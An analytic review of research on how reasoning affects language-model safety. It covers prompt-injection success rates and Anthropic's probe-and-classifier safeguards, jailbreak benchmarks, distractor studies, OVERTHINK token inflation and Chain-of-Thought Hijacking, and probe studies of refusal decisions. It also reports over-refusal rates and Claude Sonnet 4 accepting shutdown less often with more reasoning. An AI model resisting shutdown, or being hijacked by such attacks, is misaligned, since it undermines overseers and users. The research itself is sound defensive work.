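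The newer safeguards have two layers. Programs called probes inspect the material an agent retrieves and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. If an instruction gets through, a classifier can still block a dangerous tool call. Anthropic offers the combination as "auto mode". An attack has to get past the model and both layers to succeed, so turning the model's thinking on or off affects the outcome much less.

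With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in either thinking mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented this as a possible solution, but noted that OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Zero in 129 environments is impressive, but the true rate could still be above zero. If 2.3% of all such environments were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to products that use auto mode. VentureBeat points out that customers who reached Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API did not get the safeguards, so the higher rates applied to them.

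In the other two tests, Anthropic used only the probes, and more attacks still succeeded. In the coding test, the probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 to 2.1% with thinking and 4.1% without, so thinking still helped. Against Opus 5, the rate was 0.18% with or without thinking. In the computer-use test, the rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes were on. Anthropic attributes this to chance, since the increase was one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

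### Results from other developers

VentureBeat's comparison of Anthropic's disclosures with those of OpenAI, Google and Meta includes no paired rates from the other three. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score of 0.963 on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services, down from 0.998 for the previous model. Google claimed better resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no figure. Meta reported that its protective software cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public test, but that result measures the effect of the software, not of reasoning.

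The closest substitute for an on/off experiment on an OpenAI model is Yin and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6-Terra, which varied reasoning effort but had no setting without reasoning. Higher effort helped only slightly.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 compares several companies' models on one benchmark, all with thinking on. Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are static, and the card's table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

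| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards too. Anthropic may also have chosen to report a benchmark on which its models do well. Still, every model in the table was reasoning, so having a reasoning stage can't explain the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

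People who could adapt their attacks also had little success against Claude. Gray Swan ran a week-long prize contest covering 11 scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use. With thinking at high effort, 0.19% of attacks succeeded against each of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The contest had no browser category, so a good result in it was weak evidence of how a model would handle hostile web pages. Professional testers had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in nearly a third of their browser attempts.

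### Paired results by model and task

The table lists the share of failures in each mode, so lower numbers are better. For harmful requests, a failure is an unsafe response. For prompt injection, it is a successful attempt against a model without safeguards.

| Model | Task | With thinking | Without thinking | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Plain harmful requests | 2.7% | 1.0% | None |
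| Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests with jailbreaks | 48.0% | 24.4% | Static |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | Plain harmful requests | 25.0% | 0.2% | None |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | Harmful requests with jailbreaks | 57.9% | 15.7% | Static |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt injection, coding | 12.71% | 45.26% | Adaptive, trained partly on this model |
| Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% | Adapted to earlier models |
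| Sonnet 5 | Prompt injection, coding | 0.31% | 0.29% | Adapted to earlier models |
| Opus 5 | Prompt injection, coding | 0.56% | 0.41% | Adapted to earlier models |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt injection, computer use | 12.0% | 14.4% | Adaptive |
| Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% | Adaptive |
| Sonnet 5 | Prompt injection, computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% | Adaptive |
| Opus 5 | Prompt injection, computer use | 0.54% | 0.39% | Adaptive |
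| Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt injection, browser | 50.7% | 47.3% | Adaptive |
| Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% | Adaptive |
| Sonnet 5 | Prompt injection, browser | 0.93% | 1.01% | Adaptive |
| Opus 5 | Prompt injection, browser | 3.70% | 4.30% | Adaptive |

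## Inputs that mislead or exploit the reasoning

Reasoning before answering lets a model check a prompt for tricks, but it can also lead the model to use material it should ignore. This can happen with ordinary questions, for example if they contain irrelevant numbers or leave out a necessary fact. An attacker can cause it too, either to make the model use more computation or to get it to comply with a harmful request.

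### Simple questions with distractors

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, including R1 but not o1. In the simplest task, the model had to count two objects, so the correct answer was always 2. The researchers inserted one to five distractors, either numerical statements or pieces of Python code, between the description of the objects and the question.

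An invented question of this kind might read: "You have an apple and an orange. There is a 40% chance that the apple is a Braeburn. Calculate how many fruits you have." The 40% only concerns the variety of apple, so there are two fruits. A model that answers immediately will probably write 2. A model that reasons at length might also get to 2, but then try to use the 40%, treat it as the chance that there is an apple at all, and answer 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. Gema and colleagues saw this pattern in real traces, where the models first focused on the distractor, then considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractor.

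The researchers compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked the model to use a particular reasoning budget. In the other, they let the model choose how long to reason, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer for the three models they discuss most.

| Task | Who chose the length | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | R1 |
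|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | Researchers | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Little change | Little change |
| Counting, numerical distractors | Model | Similar fall | Little change | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, code distractors | Researchers | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | Little change |
| Counting, code distractors | Model | Smaller fall | No clear trend | Little change |
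| Logic puzzles | Researchers | Rose, fell, then recovered | No clear trend | Fell, but within the margin of error |
| Logic puzzles | Model | Fell | Fell | Fell |

R1's drop in accuracy from 70% to 30% is the most dramatic result, but it's weak evidence that long reasoning causes errors because R1 chose how long to reason. Confusion about a question could have made a response both longer and wrong. R1's accuracy barely changed on the same task when the researchers set the reasoning budget. The evidence that long reasoning causes errors is stronger for Opus 4, whose accuracy fell in both setups.

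The logic puzzles required the model to keep track of many clues about who lives where or does which job, with no single distractor to mislead it. In the shortest traces, the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it often tried every arrangement and second-guessed correct deductions.

Familiar wording could also mislead a model. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were, to which the answer is one. Models often recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, o3 became more accurate as they added distractors, probably because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise.

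In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Hours studied was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved. Including 8 or 16 examples of students with their real grades largely fixed the problem.

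Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, one of which adds irrelevant context, longer reasoning did no harm. Trends were flat or noisy on most of their safety-related questions. One exception was a question about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and in 47% with the most reasoning.

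All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of shorter and longer responses on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With distractors, they were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. This suggests the pattern extends beyond counting puzzles. But the experiment again did not fix the length of responses, so confusion could explain both the extra length and the errors.

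### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

The best-known distractor is a fact about cats. In March 2025, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues reported in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* that adding one of three short sentences to mathematics problems made reasoning models more likely to answer wrongly. The sentences were general advice about saving money, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer might be around 175.

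The abstract describes an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer. In the results, R1's error rate on 225 problems tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, an increase of 200%. The error rate of a distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters reached 8.0%, 2.8 times its normal level.

Even the tripling overstates the effect, because the 4.5% counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If R1 errs independently 1.5% of the time, it would make at least one mistake in three ordinary attempts about 4.4% of the time. The results for single sentences are more informative. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats seems to have had no effect on R1, with a ratio of 1.0, but it raised the distilled model's error rate by about a quarter. The abstract's claim that the cat sentence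 more than doubles the chance of an error doesn't match these figures.

The most effective sentence is also the least irrelevant, since it suggests a wrong answer. A person might be influenced by it too.

The sentences also made some responses longer. R1's responses more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for o1, 6.0% for o3-mini and 32.5% for the distilled model. Some of this is chance, because response length varies even when the prompt stays the same.

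Text added to a mathematics problem can still mislead newer models. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a model trained to write misleading hints, which typically start with a valid step and then introduce an error. Adding these hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on difficult mathematics benchmarks, even though the model that wrote them was trained against a different model. A false argument is much more misleading than an irrelevant sentence, so this result doesn't show that irrelevant sentences still mislead newer models. The paper also uses the hints to train a model to resist distractions.

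### Questions that cannot be answered

If the earlier cafeteria problem didn't say how many apples the cafeteria bought, a model should point out that the number is missing. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing a necessary fact from 582 school math problems. It measured how often each model identified the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

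| Model | Reasoning stage | Identified the gap | Tokens, fact missing | Tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 40.0% | 762 | 449 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost three times as much when a question lacked a fact needed to answer it, and it still usually gave an answer. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. Reasoning models often detected the missing fact early in the trace, but then reread the question, guessed what the user meant and kept reasoning.

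o1 is the exception. It identified the gap more often than any other model in the study, so a reasoning stage doesn't necessarily make a model worse at this. o1 and R1 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what made o1 better.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is a broader test, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack necessary details, such as a question about a dog's dose of medicine that doesn't give the dog's weight. A model succeeds if it declines to give a definite answer, for example by saying it doesn't know or asking for details.

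The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were made from. DeepSeek made R1-70b from Llama 3.3, and another team made s1.1-32B from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often, even though they were better at answering answerable questions. In Fan and colleagues' test, s1.1-32B identified the missing fact 16.0% of the time, far less often than the Qwen model it came from.

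Fine-tuning could explain these differences, as it could in the earlier comparisons of distilled models. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested the same reasoning model with budgets from 512 to 4,096 tokens. On mathematics questions, s1.1-32B got more accurate with larger budgets, but its abstention rate either didn't improve or fell. R1-70b showed the same trend. Changing o1's effort setting gave mixed results.

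The researchers suspect that the problem comes from training that rewards definite answers. When they measured abstention after each training stage of Tülu 3, an open family of models, it fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This fits DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, in which the accuracy reward scored a wrong guess no lower than an abstention.

The reasoning traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on this, and proposed a method to reduce that failure. If that is right, the models need training or instructions to act on what they have found, rather than more reasoning to discover that something is missing. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that described when to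 abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without making them decline many more answerable questions.

Newer models have replaced all those in these abstention studies, and developers can fairly easily change a reward for guessing, so the figures may not apply to 2026 models.

### Making the model reason at someone else's expense

Model developers charge for reasoning tokens, including those the user can't see. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed in *OVERTHINK* that text planted in material a model reads can make the model reason at great length while still answering the user correctly. The company running the application usually pays for the extra tokens, and users may notice only a delay.

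The largest increase was for o1 on a set of factual questions, where it went from about 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, or 46 times as many. It still answered every question correctly. On the same set, R1 went from 220 tokens to 4,450, about 20 times as many. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, R1's token use at most doubled.

This weakness persists in newer models, as Kumar and colleagues found when they compared successive models under the same attack in a later version of the work. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini 2,180. At the prices the researchers give, those tokens cost about 3.6 cents per question for GPT-5 and 1 cent for o3-mini.

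Coding agents were also affected. In each agent's worst case, reasoning tokens rose to 2.8 times the normal level for Claude Code, 4.3 times for OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 times for OpenCode running the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. All the agents' programs still passed their tests, so a developer who checked only the finished work would see nothing wrong.

Three guardrails, programs that screen prompts for attacks, flagged none of the planted text. They look for jailbreaks and forbidden content, and the planted text contains no harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues also tried cleaning the material before the model read it, either by having GPT-4o remove anything irrelevant to the user's question or by having a model paraphrase the material. They tested each method against a general version of the attack and a version tailored to the material. Without an attack or a defence, the model used 540 reasoning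 tokens and was right 60% of the time.

| Defence | General attack, tokens | General attack, accuracy | Tailored attack, tokens | Tailored attack, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,710 | 100% | Not given | Not given |
| Filtering | 3,030 | 0% | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 250 | 50% | 820 | 40% |

Paraphrasing did better overall, but both methods reduced accuracy. The accuracy figures are all multiples of ten and include an unexplained rise from 60% to 100% under attack, so the sample was probably very small. The researchers also suggest monitoring the trace, or using only the user's question, which an attacker can't alter, to decide how much reasoning to allow. A fixed cap on reasoning tokens would also limit the cost, but it would cut short some difficult but legitimate tasks.

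### Harmful requests and lengthened reasoning

Nolan (Fortune, November 2025) reported in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* that the success rate of a new attack rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at natural length and to 80% or more with extended reasoning. Nolan wrote that the vulnerability affected nearly every major model.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a preliminary test before building the attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. They gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to s1-32B, an open model closely related to the s1.1 model in the abstention tests. It complied with 27 when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51 when it reasoned as usual, and 80 when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning. The long-reasoning condition also changed the prompt, so the instruction to work step by step may have made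 the model more compliant regardless of how long it reasoned.

One attack fills the model's reasoning with harmless, unrelated work. On 100 HarmBench requests, it succeeded 100% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini, 99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 94% with o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The attack was adaptive, which makes high success rates more likely.

Changing the effort setting made little difference to how often the attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini, a newer model. It succeeded on 36 of 50 requests at minimal effort, 38 at low effort and 34 at high effort. With so few requests, these differences could easily be due to chance.

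Zhao and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI about the attack before publishing. All four acknowledged the report, and several were evaluating possible fixes. The researchers suggest monitoring a model's internal refusal signals as it reasons, or training it to keep attending to the harmful part of a prompt. Nolan wrote that early tests of a defence like this had restored safety with little effect on normal answers, but gave no figures.

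### Reasoning about the rule and reasoning about something else

These results seem to contradict OpenAI's experiments of January 2025, in which many attacks failed more often when the model reasoned for longer. The main difference is the subject of the extra reasoning. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, the prompt included an instruction to ignore certain text, and a longer trace gave the model more opportunity to return to that instruction. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the extra reasoning is about an unrelated task, so the model can produce a very long trace while hardly considering whether to refuse.

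Zhao and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3-14B. They kept the prompt the same and varied the amount of unrelated reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, an internal signal associated with refusal weakened for harmful requests but stayed much the same for harmless ones. The model's attention to the harmful part of the prompt also decreased.

In the 2026 test that split harmful requests into fragments, unrelated text made it harder for gpt-oss-120b to detect the harm, and higher reasoning effort partly offset this effect.

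The same distinction may explain why longer reasoning helped o1 ignore hostile text in arithmetic problems but made Opus 4 worse at counting fruit. OpenAI's prompts included instructions on which text to ignore, while Gema and colleagues didn't tell the models that the distractors were irrelevant. Adding such an instruction to the counting questions would test this explanation.

It doesn't explain the preliminary test of s1-32B, in which the researchers encouraged longer reasoning without adding an unrelated task. Weak safety training is a more likely explanation there. A model trained to work problems through to an answer, but with little training in when to refuse, may use the extra reasoning to work out how to comply.

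## Studies of when the model decides to refuse

Here, a model "decides" to refuse or comply when one outcome becomes so probable that further text rarely changes it. Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning shows whether reasoning changed the outcome, but not when the model decided. Researchers have looked for that point in open models by examining the network's internal activity and by cutting reasoning traces short. If a model decides before the first sentence of its trace, the reasoning that follows can do little to improve robustness.

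### What a linear probe can show

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model will refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight from the list *w*, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers collect hidden states from runs that ended in refusal and runs that ended in compliance, adjust *w* and *b* until the probe separates the two groups, and then test it on other runs.

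If the probe predicts well, the hidden state contains information about the outcome, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. Suppose the prompts a model refused happened to be mostly English and the ones it complied with mostly French. A probe that detected only the language would predict refusals well, even if the language didn't cause them. An accurate early prediction also doesn't show that the later reasoning is useless, because the outcome may still depend on it.

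Researchers can test whether a network uses a signal by altering that signal during a run and checking whether the behaviour changes. This is called steering. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering then changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the behaviour changed, the trace often contained made-up reasons for the new choice.

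### Predicting refusals from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. All the harmful prompts were adversarial. Of these, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, which Jiang and colleagues also used, and experts wrote the other 500, which covered weapons, terrorism and crime. Most of the harmless prompts looked suspicious. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

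| Model | Parameters | Compliance with harmful prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts | Probe score (AUROC), all prompts | Main effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.97 | More compliance |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.95 | More compliance |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 billion | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.90 | More compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.94 | More refusal |

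The researchers trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the trace. They measured its success mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen run that ended in refusal higher than one that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Scores for the four models ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. These apparently come from scoring harmful and harmless prompts separately, since the scores for all prompts together are slightly higher. The probe's accuracy in classifying runs as refusal or compliance, averaged over the two outcomes, was between 76% and 88%.

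The first word itself barely predicted the outcome, with scores of 0.50 to 0.60 on all prompts. This fits *First Token Matters* (2026), which found that a reasoning model's deep layers favour openings such as "Okay" whether or not the model later refuses. Ri and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states from the prompt, which predicted the outcome poorly until accuracy rose sharply near the end. The signal therefore seems to form as the model finishes reading the prompt.

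The study lacks a useful control, a test of how well the prompt's wording alone predicts refusal. Some requests are more obviously dangerous than others, so a program that only counted words might also predict many refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question instead of inventing an answer. Its probe was 7.4 percentage points better than a classifier that used the prompt's words. Hidden states can therefore contain more information than the wording does, but that margin is much less striking than a score of 0.95.

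### Answers from partial traces

Ri and colleagues next generated eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, the continuation variance is the average over traces of

4*q*(1 − *q*)

A refusal rate of 0.5 gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. A rate of 0.95 gives 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. Because there are only eight answers per cut, a model equally likely to refuse or comply would average 0.875. All four models scored below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the trace, and their scores fell further with longer pieces. The researchers conclude that later reasoning mostly follows from a decision made near the beginning.

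The average could be this low even if a sizeable minority of cases were undecided. For example, it would be about 0.175 if four in five traces always led to the same outcome and the rest were equally likely to lead to either outcome.

A bigger problem is that consistent answers at each cut don't rule out a change between cuts. If a trace led to compliance every time when cut at 20% and to refusal every time at 100%, the variance would be zero at both points. The test would catch this change only if the model resumed its reasoning after the cut. The paper refers to "continuations", but it describes sampling final answers from the shortened traces, and in a related experiment the researchers forced the model to answer at the cut. If they did so here too, the result shows that an interrupted model answers consistently, which is weaker than showing that the other 80% of the trace rarely matters.

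A more direct comparison switched thinking on and off. The researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and took the majority outcome, which was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Thinking did not improve both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model. It made three models comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. Qwen3-8B had shown the same pattern in the earlier on/off test with jailbreaks.

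Thinking changed the outcome for up to 30% of prompts, but it didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Forcing them to reason for longer than they normally would changed little, whereas it made the R1 models in Jiang and colleagues' study safer.

### Apparent changes of mind

A model can seem to change its decision partway through a trace, for example by raising a safety concern after it has begun to plan an answer. To test whether such changes matter, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts. They had three commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance.

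For each switch, the researchers generated 100 final answers from the trace before the switch and 100 from the trace after it. They called the outcome "locked" if at least 95% of the pre-switch answers agreed. About 74% of switches came when the outcome was already locked, and 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect. In a typical case of this kind, a model that would have complied 98 times in 100 might write that the request could help a criminal, then still comply 97 times in 100.

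This test is better evidence than the continuation variance is that much of the visible deliberation has no effect, because it compares answers before and after the same piece of text. But the labels are noisy, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences in a sample. A mislabelled sentence can create a switch that never happened, and such a switch would have no effect on the answer. The deliberation is sometimes real, because among the switches that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text implied.

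These results come from models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers did not test the full R1, and outsiders can't run such probes on o1. The jailbreaks were static, so the results may not hold for adaptive attacks.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. (This is a different Yin from the one who led the attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra.) They trained a probe on 256 examples and tracked its output, which they call the refusal score, from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In several models with weak safety training, the score rose, stayed high for most of the trace and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning stage. Models with better safety records, such as Phi and Qwen3's thinking version, showed little or no drop.

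The researchers traced the drop to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Switching off a small set of them, 3% by the paper's count, reduced attack success to below 10%. On the same two benchmarks, two unmodified distilled R1 models had rates between 19% and 38%. This causal test is stronger evidence than a probe alone that these heads contribute to compliance. But its published results cover only harmful requests, and the altered models may have refused more harmless ones too.

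The refusal score is harder to interpret. In the probe's training examples, every refusal was to a harmful prompt and every ordinary answer was to a harmless one, so the probe could have learned to detect harmful content instead of an intention to refuse. If so, the high scores in the middle of the trace mean that the model has detected harmful content, but it could still answer the prompt.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found that, in a medical setting, signs of a safety concern appeared separately from signs of refusal. While the model was still reading, signs of a safety concern appeared in 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it refused, all six unsafe requests it answered, and none of 20 harmless requests. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once the model began its response.

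### Whether the two accounts conflict

Taken literally, the two findings conflict, because a model can't be likely to comply from the first token and also intend to refuse until the last moment. But the two teams trained their probes on different contrasts. Ri and colleagues used the eventual outcome as the label, while Yin and colleagues compared refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. A model could represent a request as harmful throughout the trace even when it was likely to comply from the start. On this reading, both probes are accurate, and "refusal intention" is the wrong name for what the refusal score measures in the middle of a trace.

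The two teams also tested mostly different models. Two of the four families in the main experiments by Ri and colleagues, Phi and Qwen3, are the families in which Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff. Both teams examined the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, but for that model Ri and colleagues published only a measure of the distance between the hidden states of refusing and complying runs. The distance was large at the start, smaller in the middle and large again at the end, which is compatible with either account. Running both probes on the same traces would be a better test.

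The two studies' findings on trace length mostly agree. Yin and colleagues saw more refusals when they cut traces short. Ri and colleagues found that, in three of the four models they tested, compliance tended to rise as more of the trace was kept.

### When the trace changes the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) directly tested how the written reasoning affects refusal. They generated five reasoning traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, answers that shared a trace varied less than answers that shared only a prompt. The average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 for the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, and from 0.045 to 0.003 for GPT-OSS-20B.

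Part of that fall in standard deviation is an artefact of averaging. If one answer in 25 complies and the rest refuse, the standard deviation is 0.196 across all 25 but averages only 0.08 across five groups of five, even if the trace makes no difference. The prompts on which traces divided cleanly are better evidence that the trace matters. On a request about identity theft, two of the distilled model's five traces led to compliance every time, and the other three led to refusal every time.

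For prompts like this one, the researchers regenerated the rest of the trace from each successive sentence. The distilled model's first sentence often determined whether it complied or refused. An opening that treated the question as the model's own ("I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft") led to nearly full compliance, while one that described someone else asking the same thing led to refusal in all 15 runs. The same openings had similar effects on another distilled R1 model.

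In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome settled more gradually. This is consistent with the counts by Ri and colleagues, in which GPT-OSS-20B switched sides only 0.32 times per trace, but about 28% of those switches had a significant effect. Qwen3-8B switched 1.20 times per trace, and about 8% of its switches had a significant effect. Training a model to reason about safety rules may therefore make its deliberation affect the outcome more, although these models also differ in size and many other ways.

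Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts with unstable outcomes for the sentence-by-sentence test, so their result is compatible with a probe that predicts most outcomes from the first token. The model leans heavily toward refusing or complying from the start on most prompts, but on an unstable minority the outcome depends on what it happens to write.

Steering experiments also indicate that the decision to refuse depends partly on the text of the reasoning trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, reversed 39% of a distilled R1 model's refusals when they kept its trace fixed, but 94% when the model rewrote the trace under steering.

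### Easy and difficult tasks

The role of written reasoning may also depend on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved, altered one step of the written solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The written reasoning was "load-bearing" if the model followed the error to a wrong answer. Reaching the correct answer anyway showed that the altered step had not determined it. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error.

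| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled R1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama, two ordinary chat models, relied on the written steps more when the task was harder for them. The kind of error doesn't explain this, because when the researchers altered numbers, Gemma followed 3.9% of the errors in school arithmetic and 64.5% in a much harder arithmetic test. Across 29 subjects in the knowledge test, all with the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 53.7%. Human reviewers found that the automatic labels overstated error-following on the difficult reasoning test, but the three tests stayed in the same order in a random sample, with rates of 0%, 15% and 24%.

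The distilled R1 model is an exception. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning that taught it to check its work, but DeepSeek made its distilled models without reinforcement learning, so they could only have picked up that habit by imitating R1. Jia and Mu also seem to have altered steps in the answer that follows the reasoning trace. If the trace stayed in the context, the model could have read the correct solution there.

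This study also illustrates that a signal in a model's hidden states can give little control over its behaviour. Probes on Gemma's hidden states identified with 75% accuracy whether it would ignore an error, correct it or follow it. The accuracy had been 99.9% before the researchers fixed their labels, because the probe had learned quirks of the labelling. Steering along a single direction changed none of the 726 cases in which Gemma ignored the error. Steering along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases in which it followed the error.

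Jia and Mu did not test refusals, but their result suggests a difference between easy refusals and hard judgements. A model can recognise a plain request for malware without reasoning, so it does no harm if the model decides to refuse before it reasons, as Ri and colleagues accept. The reasoning trace should matter more when the model has to infer the harm from scattered fragments, as in Fu and colleagues' test, where higher reasoning effort helped.

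The prompts that Ri and colleagues used don't fit this division neatly. They were hard by error rate, since Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful ones, but the outcomes were still predictable from the first token. This may be because a successful jailbreak makes a hard judgement look easy. A model can answer a disguised request without assessing whether it is harmful, whereas it can't finish a long calculation without doing the steps.

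The published results aren't broken down by difficulty, so they can't confirm this. Researchers could test it by altering one step in the model's reasoning trace for a borderline request, as Jia and Mu did with ordinary problems, and measuring how often the decision to refuse changes.

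## Training experiments on open reasoning models

Researchers at Huawei compared 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. They attribute this to the models' ability to reason and reflect. But two of the three were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and OpenAI had trained at least the smaller one with deliberative alignment, so safety training could explain the ranking equally well.

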